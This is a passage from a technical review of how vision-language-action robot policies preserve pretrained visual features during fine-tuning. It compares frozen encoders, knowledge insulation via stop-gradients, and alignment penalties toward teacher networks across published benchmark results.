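For MiniVLA-OFT on SimplerEnv, freezing DINOv2 did about as well, with 30.5% on familiar tasks and 33.6% on shifted ones. MAPS made little difference to MiniVLA-VQ, which scored highest of the three on SimplerEnv without it. The real-arm gains are large, but each average comes from only 40 attempts. The policy learned from only 600 demonstrations, and Huang and colleagues suspect that full fine-tuning overfitted to them. They didn't test a frozen encoder on the real arm. They also set the maximum strength separately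 for each model and benchmark, at values from 0.5 to 3.2, which gave MAPS an extra chance to fit each test.

### Frozen backbones in other designs

VLA-Adapter and SmolVLA both work with the whole backbone frozen, though fine-tuning with LoRA still improved VLA-Adapter. With a frozen backbone, VLA-Adapter scored 86.4% on LIBERO's long tasks, but Huang and colleagues measured only 19% for it with all its pretrained layers frozen. Their version had to learn 90 tasks rather than ten, which may account for some of the difference.

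In *FROST-Drive*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue for freezing the vision encoder in self-driving cars. They used the vision encoders from InternVL3, a family of VLMs, without the language models. A trainable transformer combines the features from five cameras with the car's recent motion and a command such as "go left". A recurrent network then predicts the car's path for the next five seconds. Any path close enough to a reference path gets the maximum rater score of ten. The path error is the average distance from that reference.

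| Source of the encoder | Encoder weights | Encoder training | Rater score | Path error over 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier | 300 million | Frozen | 7.39 | 3.08 |
| Ordinary vision transformer | 300 million | Fine-tuned | 7.79 | 2.15 |
| InternVL3 14B | 300 million | Frozen | 8.17 | 1.88 |
| InternVL3 14B | 300 million | Fine-tuned | 8.13 | 2.19 |
| InternVL3 78B | 6 billion | Frozen | 8.24 | 1.74 |

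Dong and colleagues base their main claim on a comparison between the frozen encoder of the 78-billion-parameter model and the fine-tuned vision transformer. The frozen encoder is 20 times larger and was pretrained differently, so the gap can't be attributed to freezing. Comparing the two 14B rows isolates the effect of freezing better. In that comparison, freezing raised the rater score by only 0.04, about twice the uncertainty in the difference, but reduced the path error by 14%.

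The result may not apply to robot arms. Dong and colleagues compared predicted paths with recorded drives, so the car never had to recover from its own mistakes. The scoring also allows errors large enough to make a gripper miss any object on a table. At higher speeds, a path can be 1.8 metres off to the side after five seconds and still get full marks.

### Which differences could explain the disagreement

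The last column gives the change from full fine-tuning to frozen vision, with familiar and shifted tests separated by a slash.

| Study | Earlier robot training | Data for the policy | Test scenes | What produces the actions | Effect of freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, WidowX | None | BridgeData V2 | Real sink | Language model | −33 points |
| Kim and colleagues, Franka | Large robot mixture | 10–150 demonstrations per task | Familiar / shifted | Language model | −39 / +9 points |
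| Zhang and colleagues, Calvin | None | Three simulated scenes | New colours | Head with 7–12 million weights | −1.0 to −3.0 tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues, SimplerEnv | None | BridgeData V2 | Simulated versions of real scenes | Head with 7–12 million weights | −21 to −42 points |
| Huang and colleagues, SimplerEnv | None | BridgeData V2 | Familiar / shifted | Small regression head | +7 / +6 points |
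| Huang and colleagues, LIBERO | None | 90 simulated tasks | Familiar / new tasks | VLA-Adapter's head, about 97 million weights | +9 / 0 points |
| Dong and colleagues, driving | None | Recorded drives | Other recorded drives | Transformer and recurrent network | +0.04 on a ten-point score |

Shifted test scenes don't explain the disagreement well, although general features should matter most there. Freezing greatly reduced performance on Calvin, even though the test scene had colours the policies had never seen. Huang and colleagues found that freezing helped in familiar conditions as well as shifted ones.

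Training settings might explain the conflicting SimplerEnv results, but the amount of robot data can't, because both studies used BridgeData V2. Zhang and colleagues processed 512 examples per step for 50,000 steps, while Huang and colleagues trained MiniVLA-OFT on 64 per step for 100,000 steps at the same learning rate. Smaller batches give noisier updates, which could do more harm to pretrained features. MiniVLA-VQ was trained on as many examples in total as MiniVLA-OFT, but in larger batches and at a fifth of the learning rate, and full fine-tuning worked far better for it. However, its head was also different, so this comparison is inconclusive. If a high learning rate was the cause, using a lower one for the encoder might have removed the apparent advantage of freezing.

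The studies also used different encoders. Huang and colleagues' policies included DINOv2, whereas Kim and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested freezing on encoders from VLMs that lacked it. A frozen DINOv2 might supply some of the spatial detail that the other encoders lack. It wasn't sufficient in CoRP, but CoRP had no second encoder and no large language model to process DINOv2's features.

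The effect of head size is hard to assess because other design choices change with it. VLA-Adapter's large head also reads features from every layer of its backbone, while Zhang and colleagues' small one reads a single token from the last layer. None of these studies compared frozen and trained vision encoders across different heads on the same backbone. None retuned the learning rate for each version or repeated training enough times to show how much the effect of freezing varies between runs. Rerunning Huang and colleagues' freezing tests on MiniVLA-VQ would be a good place to start, since its fully trained version already works.

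## Blocking the action head's gradient: knowledge insulation

In full fine-tuning, the action error passes back through the action head before it reaches the encoder. A VLA's action head is usually new, so the encoder's first gradients depend on the head's random initial weights. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analyzed how this affects good features, using image classifiers and a model simple enough to solve by hand. In May 2025, the company Physical Intelligence published a way to keep the head's gradient out of the pretrained network while still teaching that network about actions.

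### How an untrained head distorts good features

Suppose the encoder is a single matrix $B$ and the head a single vector $v$. For an input $x$ with the right answer $y$,

$$\hat y = v^\top B x, \qquad L = (\hat y - y)^2, \qquad \nabla_B L = 2(\hat y - y)\, v\, x^\top .$$

The encoder's gradient is the error times $v$ times $x$. After one step with learning rate $\eta$, the features of any other input $x'$ have changed by

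$$\Delta(Bx') = -2\eta\,(\hat y - y)\,(x^\top x')\, v .$$

Features change only along $v$, which is an arbitrary direction when $v$ is random. The size of the change depends on how much $x'$ overlaps with $x$, so inputs orthogonal to the training data keep their old features. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion. The head learns to fit only the changed features.

A small example shows the effect. Let the encoder compute one feature, $x_1 + x_2$, and let the right answer always be twice that. The pretrained feature is already perfect, so the head only has to learn the number 2. The training data contain just the input $(1,0)$, the head starts at −0.5, and the learning rate is 0.01. The prediction is −0.5 and the right answer is 2, so the error is −2.5. The encoder's gradient is

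$$2 \times (-2.5) \times (-0.5) \times (1,0) = (2.5,\ 0),$$

which moves the encoder from $(1,1)$ to $(0.975,1)$. The head's gradient is $2 \times (-2.5) \times 1 = -5$, which moves it to −0.45.

| Stage | Encoder | Head | Prediction for (1,0) | Prediction for (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| After one update | (0.975, 1) | −0.45 | −0.44 | −0.45 |
| End of full fine-tuning (very small steps) | (1.55, 1) | 1.29 | 2 | 1.29 |
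| End of training the head alone | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first update shrank a feature that was already correct, only because the head had the wrong sign. If the head had started at +0.5, the first update would have enlarged the feature. The correct answer is 2 for both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, but by the end of training the model gets only $(1,0)$ right.

More training can't fix this. With very small gradient steps, the squared head minus the squared familiar feature stays constant, here at −0.75. For the head to reach 2, the familiar feature would have to grow to about 2.18, which would make the prediction for $(1,0)$ 4.4. Starting the head at zero doesn't help either, because it then ends at 1.25.

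Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for linear models. If the pretrained features are perfect and the head starts at random or at zero, the model has some error on inputs outside the span of the training data throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early can't remove it. The minimum error depends on how far the head starts from the right one. They therefore propose training the head first with the encoder frozen, then fine-tuning everything. In the example, the first stage would bring the head to 2, where the error is zero, so the encoder would receive no gradient.

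They tested this on image classification, with six datasets for familiar images and ten for shifted ones, such as photographs after training on sketches.

| Training | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Head only, encoder frozen | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test images to choose when to stop training, full fine-tuning still scored lower than the frozen encoder (61.3% against 67.1%). They also measured how far the features moved on one dataset of animal photographs. Features of familiar images moved by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167, whereas in the linear model the features of unfamiliar images don't move at all. Training the head first cut both distances by a factor of almost 20.

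The theory assumes good pretrained features, which robot encoders often lack. Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning can do better on shifted images when the features are weaker. Freezing hurt Chen and colleagues' small policy even in familiar scenes, so a head trained first on the frozen features would start from a poor fit. Training the head first would still protect the encoder from the most arbitrary updates. Early gradients can also damage pretrained encoders in reinforcement learning on Atari games.

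### Two action losses, one for each part of the network

*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg et al., 2025) starts from π0, Physical Intelligence's earlier VLA. π0's backbone is PaliGemma, which consists of a vision encoder and a language model with 2 billion parameters. Its head, the action expert, is a smaller transformer with 300 million new weights that generates 50 actions at a time by flow matching. The expert reads the backbone's features at every layer, so its gradient also enters the backbone at every layer. In one trial, π0 picked up a piece of trash when told to put a spoon in a bin.

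π0-FAST avoids the new head by training the language model to write actions as tokens. FAST, its tokeniser, describes each joint's movement over time as a sum of cosine waves, rounds the coefficients and compresses them into a short string of tokens. The policy follows instructions well but is slow, taking about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement on a desktop graphics card.

Knowledge insulation uses both kinds of output. The backbone learns to predict FAST tokens and also trains on general vision-language data, such as captions, questions about images and object locations. The expert learns continuous actions from the backbone's features through a stop-gradient, written $\mathrm{sg}$, which passes the features forward unchanged but treats them as constants during backpropagation. At run time, only the fast expert generates the robot's actions.

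The two parts meet only in the attention layers. There, each position in the sequence compares its query $Q$ with the keys $K$ of other positions, and the matches determine how much weight it gives to their values $V$. With $b$ for the backbone and $a$ for the action expert, the attention weights are

$$\begin{pmatrix} P_{bb} & 0 \\ P_{ab} & P_{aa} \end{pmatrix} = \mathrm{softmax}\left( \begin{pmatrix} Q_b K_b^\top & 0 \\ Q_a\,\mathrm{sg}(K_b^\top) & Q_a K_a^\top \end{pmatrix} + A \right),$$

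and the layer's outputs are

$$E_b = P_{bb} V_b, \qquad E_a = P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa} V_a .$$

The mask $A$ is $-\infty$ wherever one position may not attend to another. The zero in the top right corner appears because the backbone's tokens may not attend to the expert's. The mask also stops the expert from attending to the FAST tokens, since it could otherwise copy the target actions from them.

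The joint loss adds the two objectives:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[ -\sum_{j} M^{\ell}_j \log p_\theta(\hat\ell_{j+1}\mid x_{1:j}) \;+\; \alpha\, M^{\text{act}} \left\| \omega - a_{1:H} - f^a_\theta\big(a^{\tau,\omega}_{1:H}\big) \right\|^2 \right].$$

In the first term, $\hat\ell$ contains ordinary text and FAST tokens. The second term is the flow-matching loss that CoRP uses, with the sign of the target reversed; $f^a_\theta$ is the expert, $\omega$ is the noise and $a^{\tau,\omega}_{1:H}$ are the noisy actions. The masks $M^\ell$ and $M^{\text{act}}$ switch off the parts of the loss for which an example has no data, so a captioned photograph trains only the text part. Because the stop-gradient makes the two terms train separate weights, Driess and colleagues could set $\alpha = 1$.

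The stop-gradient does not change the forward pass, so a policy with given weights computes the same actions with or without it. In *FineART*, Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026) trace the derivative layer by layer and show that the flow-matching loss contributes no gradient to any backbone weight, while the token loss still does. In the linear model, insulation corresponds to removing the update that came through the random $v$. The backbone instead learns about actions through the language model's output layer, which is already pretrained.

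### Results on real robots

Driess and colleagues tested single-arm, two-arm and mobile two-arm robots, with ten trials per task for each policy. The tasks included sorting 12 objects from a table into two containers, folding a shirt, and putting things away in a kitchen drawer. The drawer task tests both precision and language because the robot has to open the drawer and pick the right objects in a place it hasn't seen before.

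| Policy | Losses that train the backbone | Result on the drawer task |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | Flow matching | Trouble following instructions |
| Joint training | Flow matching, tokens | Trouble following instructions |
| Knowledge insulation | Tokens | Highest score, follows instructions well |
| Frozen backbone | None | 0% |

The frozen backbone also scored 0% on shirt folding. Its action expert had access to every layer, so the failure can't be due to untrained placeholders, which explained OpenVLA-OFT's failure. VLA-Adapter's success with a frozen backbone shows that frozen features can be enough for simulated tasks in familiar scenes, but they probably aren't enough for folding cloth or opening drawers in new rooms.

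Joint training without the stop-gradient did better under other conditions. The jointly trained policy sorted the table well when it learned from only one type of robot, but it fell behind the insulated policy when both trained on a mixture of 12 robot configurations. It could also follow instructions well if its training data included general vision-language examples. Co-training on such examples and blocking the gradient therefore protect some of the same knowledge, so using one may reduce the benefit of adding the other.

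Another comparison suggests that the expert's random weights cause the poor instruction-following. Driess and colleagues built a version that generates continuous actions with the backbone's own weights and adds only small untrained projections. It followed instructions better than π0, even though the continuous-action loss trained its backbone. But they judged what the backbone had lost from the robots' behavior and didn't test how well it could still answer questions about images. Poor instruction-following might also come from a policy that ignores text the backbone still understands.

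On the table task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to match the insulated policy. The token loss is a more likely cause of this speed-up than blocking the gradient, which Choghari and colleagues credit. π0 lacked both, and π0-FAST learned just as quickly as the insulated policy. Computing both losses adds about 20% overhead to training, which still leaves a large saving. A simpler scheme that turned every number in every action into its own token helped less than FAST.

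The advantage is much smaller on standard benchmarks. On DROID, a set of real tabletop tasks in unfamiliar scenes, the insulated policy scored 0.55, π0 scored 0.49 and π0-FAST scored 0.45, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. On LIBERO, the success rates in per cent were:

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 |
| π0-FAST | 96.4 | 96.8 | 88.6 | 60.2 |
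| Insulated, no earlier robot training | 96.6 | 97.2 | 94.6 | 84.8 |
| Insulated, trained on many robots first | 98.0 | 97.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |

π0, with its gradient open, does as well as either insulated policy. LIBERO's familiar test scenes are again a poor check on lost general knowledge.

### What has to replace the blocked gradient

Driess and colleagues say that blocking the gradient makes sense only if the backbone also learns to predict actions directly. Without the action tokens, no loss would train the backbone to represent the details that matter for movement. It would still learn from captions and questions, but the action expert would have to work with whatever features it learned from them, so for control the backbone would be close to frozen.

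The vision encoder and language model keep training on the robot's actions through the tokens, so insulation differs from freezing. It also differs from ordinary fine-tuning, because the action head's gradient never reaches the backbone. The encoder's embeddings can still drift, since insulation restricts which loss changes them but doesn't limit the size of the change.

Driess and colleagues did not train a version with a blocked gradient and no action tokens. Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) did so in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, mainly for self-driving cars. They used a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL backbone with a flow-matching expert, and trained versions with and without action tokens and with the gradient open or blocked. They kept the general vision-language data in every version.

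| Test | With action tokens | Without action tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted path, recorded drives | Little difference | Open gradient about 25% lower |
| Progress along the route, simulated driving | Open gradient about 17% higher | Open gradient about 40% higher |

On recorded drives, blocking the gradient did no harm when tokens supplied the missing signal but considerable harm when they didn't, which supports Driess and colleagues' condition almost exactly. The same pattern held when Hancock and colleagues first trained the expert for 100,000 steps against a frozen backbone and then trained both. This two-stage training is Kumar and colleagues' remedy applied to a VLA.

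Results from simulated driving contradict the case for insulation. In these tests, where the car's actions affect the situations it faces next, letting the action head's gradient reach the backbone helped even when the backbone was also trained on action tokens. It also improved progress on robot manipulation tasks, with and without token training. Tokens and continuous actions describe the same movement, but rounding actions into tokens discards some detail, which the flow-matching loss may teach the backbone. Hancock and colleagues compared fixed checkpoints, and their confidence intervals account for the choice of test scenes but not for variation between training runs.

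Hancock and colleagues list two driving models, Qwen-Drive-1.0 and UniDriveVLA, that block the expert's gradient and have no action tokens. The group's results suggest that both models could improve by adding action tokens or letting the gradient through.

A head that doesn't control the robot can also hurt the policy. *Wiring Matters* (2026) added a head to a VLA to predict affordances, the ways a robot can act on an object. When the head's gradient entered the backbone, average success on LIBERO was 85.5%, 7.6 points below the same policy without the head. When the gradient was blocked, success was 96.2%. The unblocked gradient left success on LIBERO's object tasks at 100% and mainly hurt the policy's ability to connect an instruction with the right target. Driess and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in π0. The policy in *Wiring Matters* had another source of action training, so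 blocking the added head's gradient didn't remove anything the backbone needed to act.

### Insulation in LabVLA and FineART

Physical Intelligence kept the method for π0.6, a later VLA, according to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026). Other groups have adopted it, but few have measured its effect.

In *LabVLA*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for laboratory work such as pouring liquids and heating beakers. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL backbone to predict FAST tokens, then added the expert and trained both with a stop-gradient. This order prepares the encoder for the head, the reverse of Kumar and colleagues' approach. The expert reads only the backbone's output features, not the keys and values of every layer, and they apply the stop-gradient to those features.

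On six simulated laboratory tasks, with 120 attempts at each, LabVLA succeeded 71.1% of the time in familiar conditions and 70.0% in altered ones. π0 came second with 63.3% and 63.2%. LabVLA also had a different backbone and its own laboratory data, so its lead can't be attributed to insulation. Ren and colleagues report no test in which the action expert's gradient reaches the backbone. They say only that training the backbone on the flow-matching loss made its features less reliable for the expert.

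Choghari and colleagues ran such a test on FineART, a collection of 40,543 demonstrations by a two-armed robot, each divided into labelled subtasks such as picking up a plate. They trained π0.5 with and without insulation, and with and without also having it predict the next subtask in words. Every version kept the FAST loss. The table gives the average success rate on six real tasks, with 25 attempts at each.

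| | Gradient blocked | Gradient open |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts subtasks | 28.0% | 24.7% |
| Doesn't predict subtasks | 26.0% | 17.3% |

Each average has a standard error of three to four points, so the 3.3-point gain in the upper row could easily be chance, and the 8.7-point gain in the lower row is only suggestive. Insulation also didn't help on every task. Among the policies that predict subtasks, the one with an open gradient folded a towel 44% of the time, against 32% for the insulated one. If the difference between the rows is real, it resembles what Driess and colleagues found with general vision-language data. Predicting subtasks also trains the backbone on language, which may reduce the need for insulation.

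FineART is also a weak test of the argument about random heads, because its policies started from the released π0.5, whose expert had presumably already been trained. If so, any benefit from blocking the gradient would need another explanation.

Different loss weights could be one reason for the disagreement. Choghari and colleagues gave the flow-matching loss ten times the weight of the token loss. With a stop-gradient, that factor has little effect on the backbone, but with the gradient open, it multiplies the expert's influence on the backbone by ten. Hancock and colleagues weighted the two losses equally and found that an open gradient helped. The robots, data and backbones also differ, so the weights may not explain the disagreement. Repeating FineART's open-gradient runs with equal weights would test this directly.

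## Holding a fine-tuned encoder near its pretrained features

Another approach lets the action loss train the encoder while tying some of a VLA's features to those of a fixed network. This restrains those features directly, whereas MAPS restrains features only through the weights and knowledge insulation doesn't limit how far they can move. Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) tried this approach on OpenVLA in *Don't Blind Your VLA*, after examining how action training had changed the model.

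### Measuring the damage from action training

Kachaev and colleagues first tested whether OpenVLA still separates kinds of objects. They showed it photographs of cups, bottles and knives, asked whether it saw the named object, and took the middle-layer embeddings at the object's name. They then plotted these embeddings in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep near neighbours together. The three categories formed separate clusters in Prismatic, the VLM underlying OpenVLA, but overlapped heavily in OpenVLA.

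Kachaev and colleagues call this representation collapse, but the map doesn't show collapse as defined here. t-SNE distorts distances and doesn't measure rank, so embeddings that overlap on the map could still span all their dimensions. The overlap might reflect forgetting, but the evidence for that is also weak, because the embeddings belong to a word in the question, and three different words could form three clusters even in a model that ignored the photographs. The appendix describes the plots as illustrative only.

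Attention maps show which image patches a model attends to most. In Qwen2.5-VL, attention concentrated on the named object, while in OpenVLA it spread to the background and other objects. These models have different backbones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of action training. It also can't establish collapse or forgetting, because a model can attend to the wrong patch while its features remain intact.

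VL-Think, a set of eight simulated tasks, comes closer to measuring forgetting. OpenVLA has to put a carrot on the board that shows a named concept, and the carrot always starts where the arm can grasp it reliably. Prismatic receives a still image of the same scene and has to determine whether that board is present and where.

| Concept | Prismatic | OpenVLA | OpenVLA with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
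| Colour | 69% | 69% | 82% |
| Shape | 59% | 40% | 48% |
| Public information signs | 62% | 24% | 30% |
| Weather icons | 62% | 32% | 27% |
| Traffic signs | 48% | 29% | 28% |
| Arrows | 47% | 26% | 24% |
| Odd or even numbers | 45% | 43% | 42% |
| Laundry symbols | 37% | 30% | 29% |

OpenVLA matched Prismatic on colour, so clumsy movement can't explain the large drops on signs and icons. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA forgot concepts missing from its robot data. But the two models were tested differently, and OpenVLA may still recognise a weather icon without having learned to connect it to an arm movement.

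A linear probe tests a model's visual features without relying on the robot's movements. A probe trained on OpenVLA's features to sort photographs into 100 ImageNet categories scored 79.9% before the model was fine-tuned on new tasks and 77.5% afterwards. This small drop counts as forgetting as defined here. OpenVLA had already trained on a large mixture of robot data before the first measurement, so the probe would have missed any earlier loss.

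### Pulling patch features towards a fixed teacher

To limit the damage, Kachaev and colleagues added a penalty to the action loss. Let $h_j$ be the features of image patch $j$ at layer 16 of OpenVLA's language model, and $z_j$ the features that a frozen vision network, the teacher, gives the same patch. A small fixed network $P$ converts $h_j$ to the teacher's number of features. For $k$ patches, the loss is

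$$L = L_{\text{action}} - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\big(P(h_j),\,z_j\big), \qquad \lambda = 0.2 .$$

The gradient passes from layer 16 back through the earlier language layers and the vision encoder, so the penalty affects all of them. $P$ stays fixed because a trainable $P$ could learn to imitate the teacher by itself, leaving OpenVLA's own features uncorrected. With a trainable $P$, success on tests with new objects and instructions fell from 61% to 54%.

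The teacher is C-RADIOv3, which learned to reproduce the features of several other vision networks. It isn't OpenVLA's original encoder, so alignment can add information as well as preserve it. The aligned model's probe accuracy was 82.1%, higher than before fine-tuning.

Kachaev and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA with LoRA on 1,400 simulated demonstrations, then tested it under 13 kinds of change. These are average success rates:

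| Change at test time | Ordinary fine-tuning | Vision encoder frozen | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, receptacles, wording (5 tests) | 53% | 3% | 61% |
| Textures and image noise (5 tests) | 66% | 2% | 72% |
| Starting positions, objects moved mid-task (3 tests) | 33% | 3% | 39% |

Alignment helped in 12 of the 13 tests. The exception was moving the object during the task, where success fell from 23% to 20%. The frozen encoder failed so completely that missing visual detail seems an unlikely cause, especially since Kim and colleagues' frozen version of a smaller OpenVLA succeeded in 47% of real attempts. Kachaev and colleagues blame a mismatch between fixed features and changing action components, but a fixed encoder gives later layers a stable input to adapt to, so a problem with the training settings seems at least as likely.

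Applying the penalty to the vision encoder's output helped less, with averages of 55%, 66% and 38%. Kachaev and colleagues infer that most of the damage occurs in the language model's layers, where image and text information mix. The gains also depend on the settings, which they appear to have chosen using these same tests. With $\lambda=3$, the average for objects and wording was 53%, no better than ordinary fine-tuning. With SigLIP as the teacher, the detailed results average 40%, but the paper's summary table lists 54%.

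### The same teacher can help one policy and harm another

A larger study a year later found that alignment often hurts performance. In *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on 16 simulated tasks and aligned it to each of 11 off-the-shelf vision encoders in turn. Without alignment, π0.5 succeeded in 84.0% of attempts in familiar scenes and 58.1% in scenes with new textures, lighting and distractors. No encoder raised the success rate in familiar scenes by more than one percentage point, and every encoder lowered it in the changed scenes, by 10 to 39 points. With a RADIO teacher from the same family as Kachaev and colleagues' teacher, the success rate in the changed scenes fell to 34.4%.

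Weaker policies did benefit. Alignment to DINOv2 raised average success by 8.3 points for OpenVLA-OFT and 4.3 for SmolVLA, but lowered it by 4.7 for π0 and 11.9 for π0.5. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a behavioral structure metric (BSM), which is similar in spirit to Xie and colleagues' S². For each recorded state $i$, they find the ten states $N(i)$ from the same task with the most similar features, then compare the expert's next 50 actions:

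$$\text{BSM} = 1 - \operatorname*{mean}_i \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{j\in N(i)}\, d(i,j)}{\operatorname{mean}_{j\neq i}\, d(i,j)},$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the difference between the two action sequences. A score near 1 means that states with similar features call for similar actions, and 0 means that the neighbours are no better than random states. DINOv2 scored 0.509, above OpenVLA-OFT (0.314) and SmolVLA (0.459) but below π0 (0.522) and π0.5 (0.544). On this account, alignment helps only if the teacher's features are better organised for action than the policy's own.

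Across 14 teachers, BSM had a correlation of 0.87 with π0.5's success in changed scenes. Most of that correlation comes from a few extreme cases, including an untrained network and a teacher that had learned from demonstrations in the changed scenes. The published scores show almost no correlation among the nine off-the-shelf encoders that aren't masked autoencoders. A fine-tuned π0 also scored well above π0.5 on BSM, yet using it as the teacher lowered success by nine points. The rule fits the comparison between policies better than the ranking of good teachers.

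The standard alignment method in this study used a trainable projector, which Kachaev and colleagues had found less effective. The projector may have added to the harm, but it can't fully explain it, because OpenVLA-OFT improved with the same kind of projector.

The teacher can also be a copy of the model itself. Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, fine-tuned VLA-Adapter with LoRA while penalising the squared difference between the VLM's features and those of a frozen copy at every language-model layer. On LIBERO-PRO, which rewords instructions and replaces or swaps objects, this penalty alone raised success from 61.0% to 68.1%. Their version of MAPS reached 64.9%. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowered success to 55.8%, though that policy may have trained too little.

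Dalal and colleagues also measured much more forgetting than Kachaev and colleagues did with their probe. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the VLM's accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, by 94% within 10,000 steps. Their full method, which also trains the model to name the direction of each movement, kept about 65% of the original accuracy. The frozen copy increased training time by 28% and memory use by 0.7 GB.

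### Leaving out the features that determine the action

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FIBERTUNE*, argue that aligning all of a policy's visual features with a teacher's can interfere with learning to act. Training may need to change how the policy represents an object's position, but a penalty on every feature pulls that representation back towards the teacher's. The researchers therefore try to protect only visual variation that leaves the action unchanged. For example, a red block and a green block in the same place may require the same movement, so the action loss does little to keep their colours distinct in the policy's features.

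Lin and colleagues call the set of representations that lead to the same output an action fiber. Finding its exact directions in a large network would take too much computation, so they estimate them with a linear probe during training. Let $r_t$ be the features of patch $t$ at one of the policy's middle layers, and $\bar r$ their average over all $T$ patches. The probe $W$ learns to predict the robot's next action $a$ by minimising $\|a-W\bar r\|^2$, with a stop-gradient so that this loss doesn't change the policy. The filter

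$$F = W^\top\left(WW^\top+\eta I\right)^{-1}W, \qquad \eta = 10^{-4},$$

picks out the directions in feature space that the probe uses. Subtracting them leaves the probe-filtered residual,

$$\tilde r_t = (I-F)\,r_t .$$

Suppose there are only two features, position and colour, and the action depends on position alone. Then $W=(1,0)$, and the filter turns a patch with features $(3,2)$ into almost exactly $(0,2)$. The penalty can now act on colour without restraining position.

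Next, a fixed, randomly initialised network $g$ converts each residual to the teacher's format. The method subtracts the average over the patches from both sets of features and scales each result to length one:

$$y_t = \frac{g(\tilde r_t)-\frac1T\sum_s g(\tilde r_s)}{\left\|g(\tilde r_t)-\frac1T\sum_s g(\tilde r_s)\right\|}, \qquad \tilde z_t = \frac{z_t-\bar z}{\|z_t-\bar z\|}, \qquad L_{\text{align}} = -\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t^\top\tilde z_t .$$

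Centring matters because a large component shared by every patch can hide the differences between them. The vectors $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average gives $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, which point in opposite directions.

The last term discourages collapse. It rewards the residuals for spreading their variation over many directions, using the logarithm of the effective rank divided by its maximum:

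$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_{\text{a}}L_{\text{align}} + \lambda_{\text{r}}L_{\text{rank}}, \qquad L_{\text{rank}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\ln p_i}{\ln K} .$$

Here $p_i$ is direction $i$'s share of the variance and $K$ is the number of directions measured.

Lin and colleagues tested each part on π0.5 policies already fine-tuned on the benchmark. The Calvin column shows how often the robot completed all five instructions in a row. "Plain alignment" is their version of Kachaev and colleagues' method.

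| Added to the action loss | Calvin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.4% | 95.75% |
| Plain alignment | 58.3% | 96.55% |
| Plain alignment and rank term | 65.6% | 95.15% |
| Residual alignment | 66.2% | 96.25% |
| Rank term on the residual | 70.5% | 95.80% |
| Full FiberTune | 72.1% | 97.10% |

Full FiberTune beat plain alignment by 13.8 points on Calvin and by about half a point on LIBERO, or 11 more successes in 2,000 attempts. Each of these results comes from one training run, but across three runs on Calvin, FiberTune again beat ordinary fine-tuning, 70.9% to 62.1%.

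Most of the gain on Calvin came from the rank term, which needs no teacher. The rank term alone, applied to the residual, raised success by nine points, and adding the teacher raised it by another 1.6 points. Preventing collapse may therefore matter more here than staying near another network's features.

The evidence for filtering is mixed. Residual alignment did better than plain alignment on Calvin, but it also introduced centring, so the gain may not come entirely from the filter. On LIBERO it did slightly worse. The rank-only tests on Calvin better isolate the filter's effect. Their results were 70.5% with the learned filter, 65.1% with no filter and 60.5% with random directions filtered out. Since each action has seven numbers, the filter removes at most seven directions, and the penalty still acts on nearly all the others.

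These experiments also provide direct evidence of collapse, which t-SNE couldn't. Lin and colleagues tracked effective rank on 64 fixed states during training on Calvin, starting from a general π0.5 checkpoint. They used a different formula, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance in direction $i$. Effective rank fell from 11.4 to 4.2 with ordinary fine-tuning, which is soft dimensional collapse, and rose to 76.6 with FiberTune. Yet the FiberTune policy completed all five instructions in only 1.3% of attempts, compared with 0.4% without FiberTune, so high rank alone doesn't make a good policy.

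On a real SO-101 arm, FiberTune succeeded in 100 of 128 attempts and ordinary fine-tuning in 93. With a green block, a colour absent from the demonstrations, the counts were 20 and 15 out of 32. Both differences could be due to chance, and the robot test didn't include plain alignment.

### A fixed encoder beside a trained one

Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, keep one encoder permanently frozen and train another, then concatenate their features:

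$$z = \big[\,f_{\phi_0}(o)\;;\;f_{\phi}(o)\,\big].$$

Grover and colleagues use two vision encoders, one frozen at the pretrained weights $\phi_0$ and one that the action loss can change. The language model learns how much to use each. π0 has only one vision encoder, so they duplicate it and freeze one copy. OpenVLA already has two different encoders, so they freeze one and train the other.

The model also writes actions as ordinary digits, such as 0.0312, so that it can reuse what it learned about text instead of giving rarely used tokens a new meaning. Half of each training batch consists of captions, spatial questions and similar vision-language data.

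| OpenVLA version | Success in familiar simulated scenes |
|---|---|
| Original | 35.0% |
| One encoder frozen | 55.6% |
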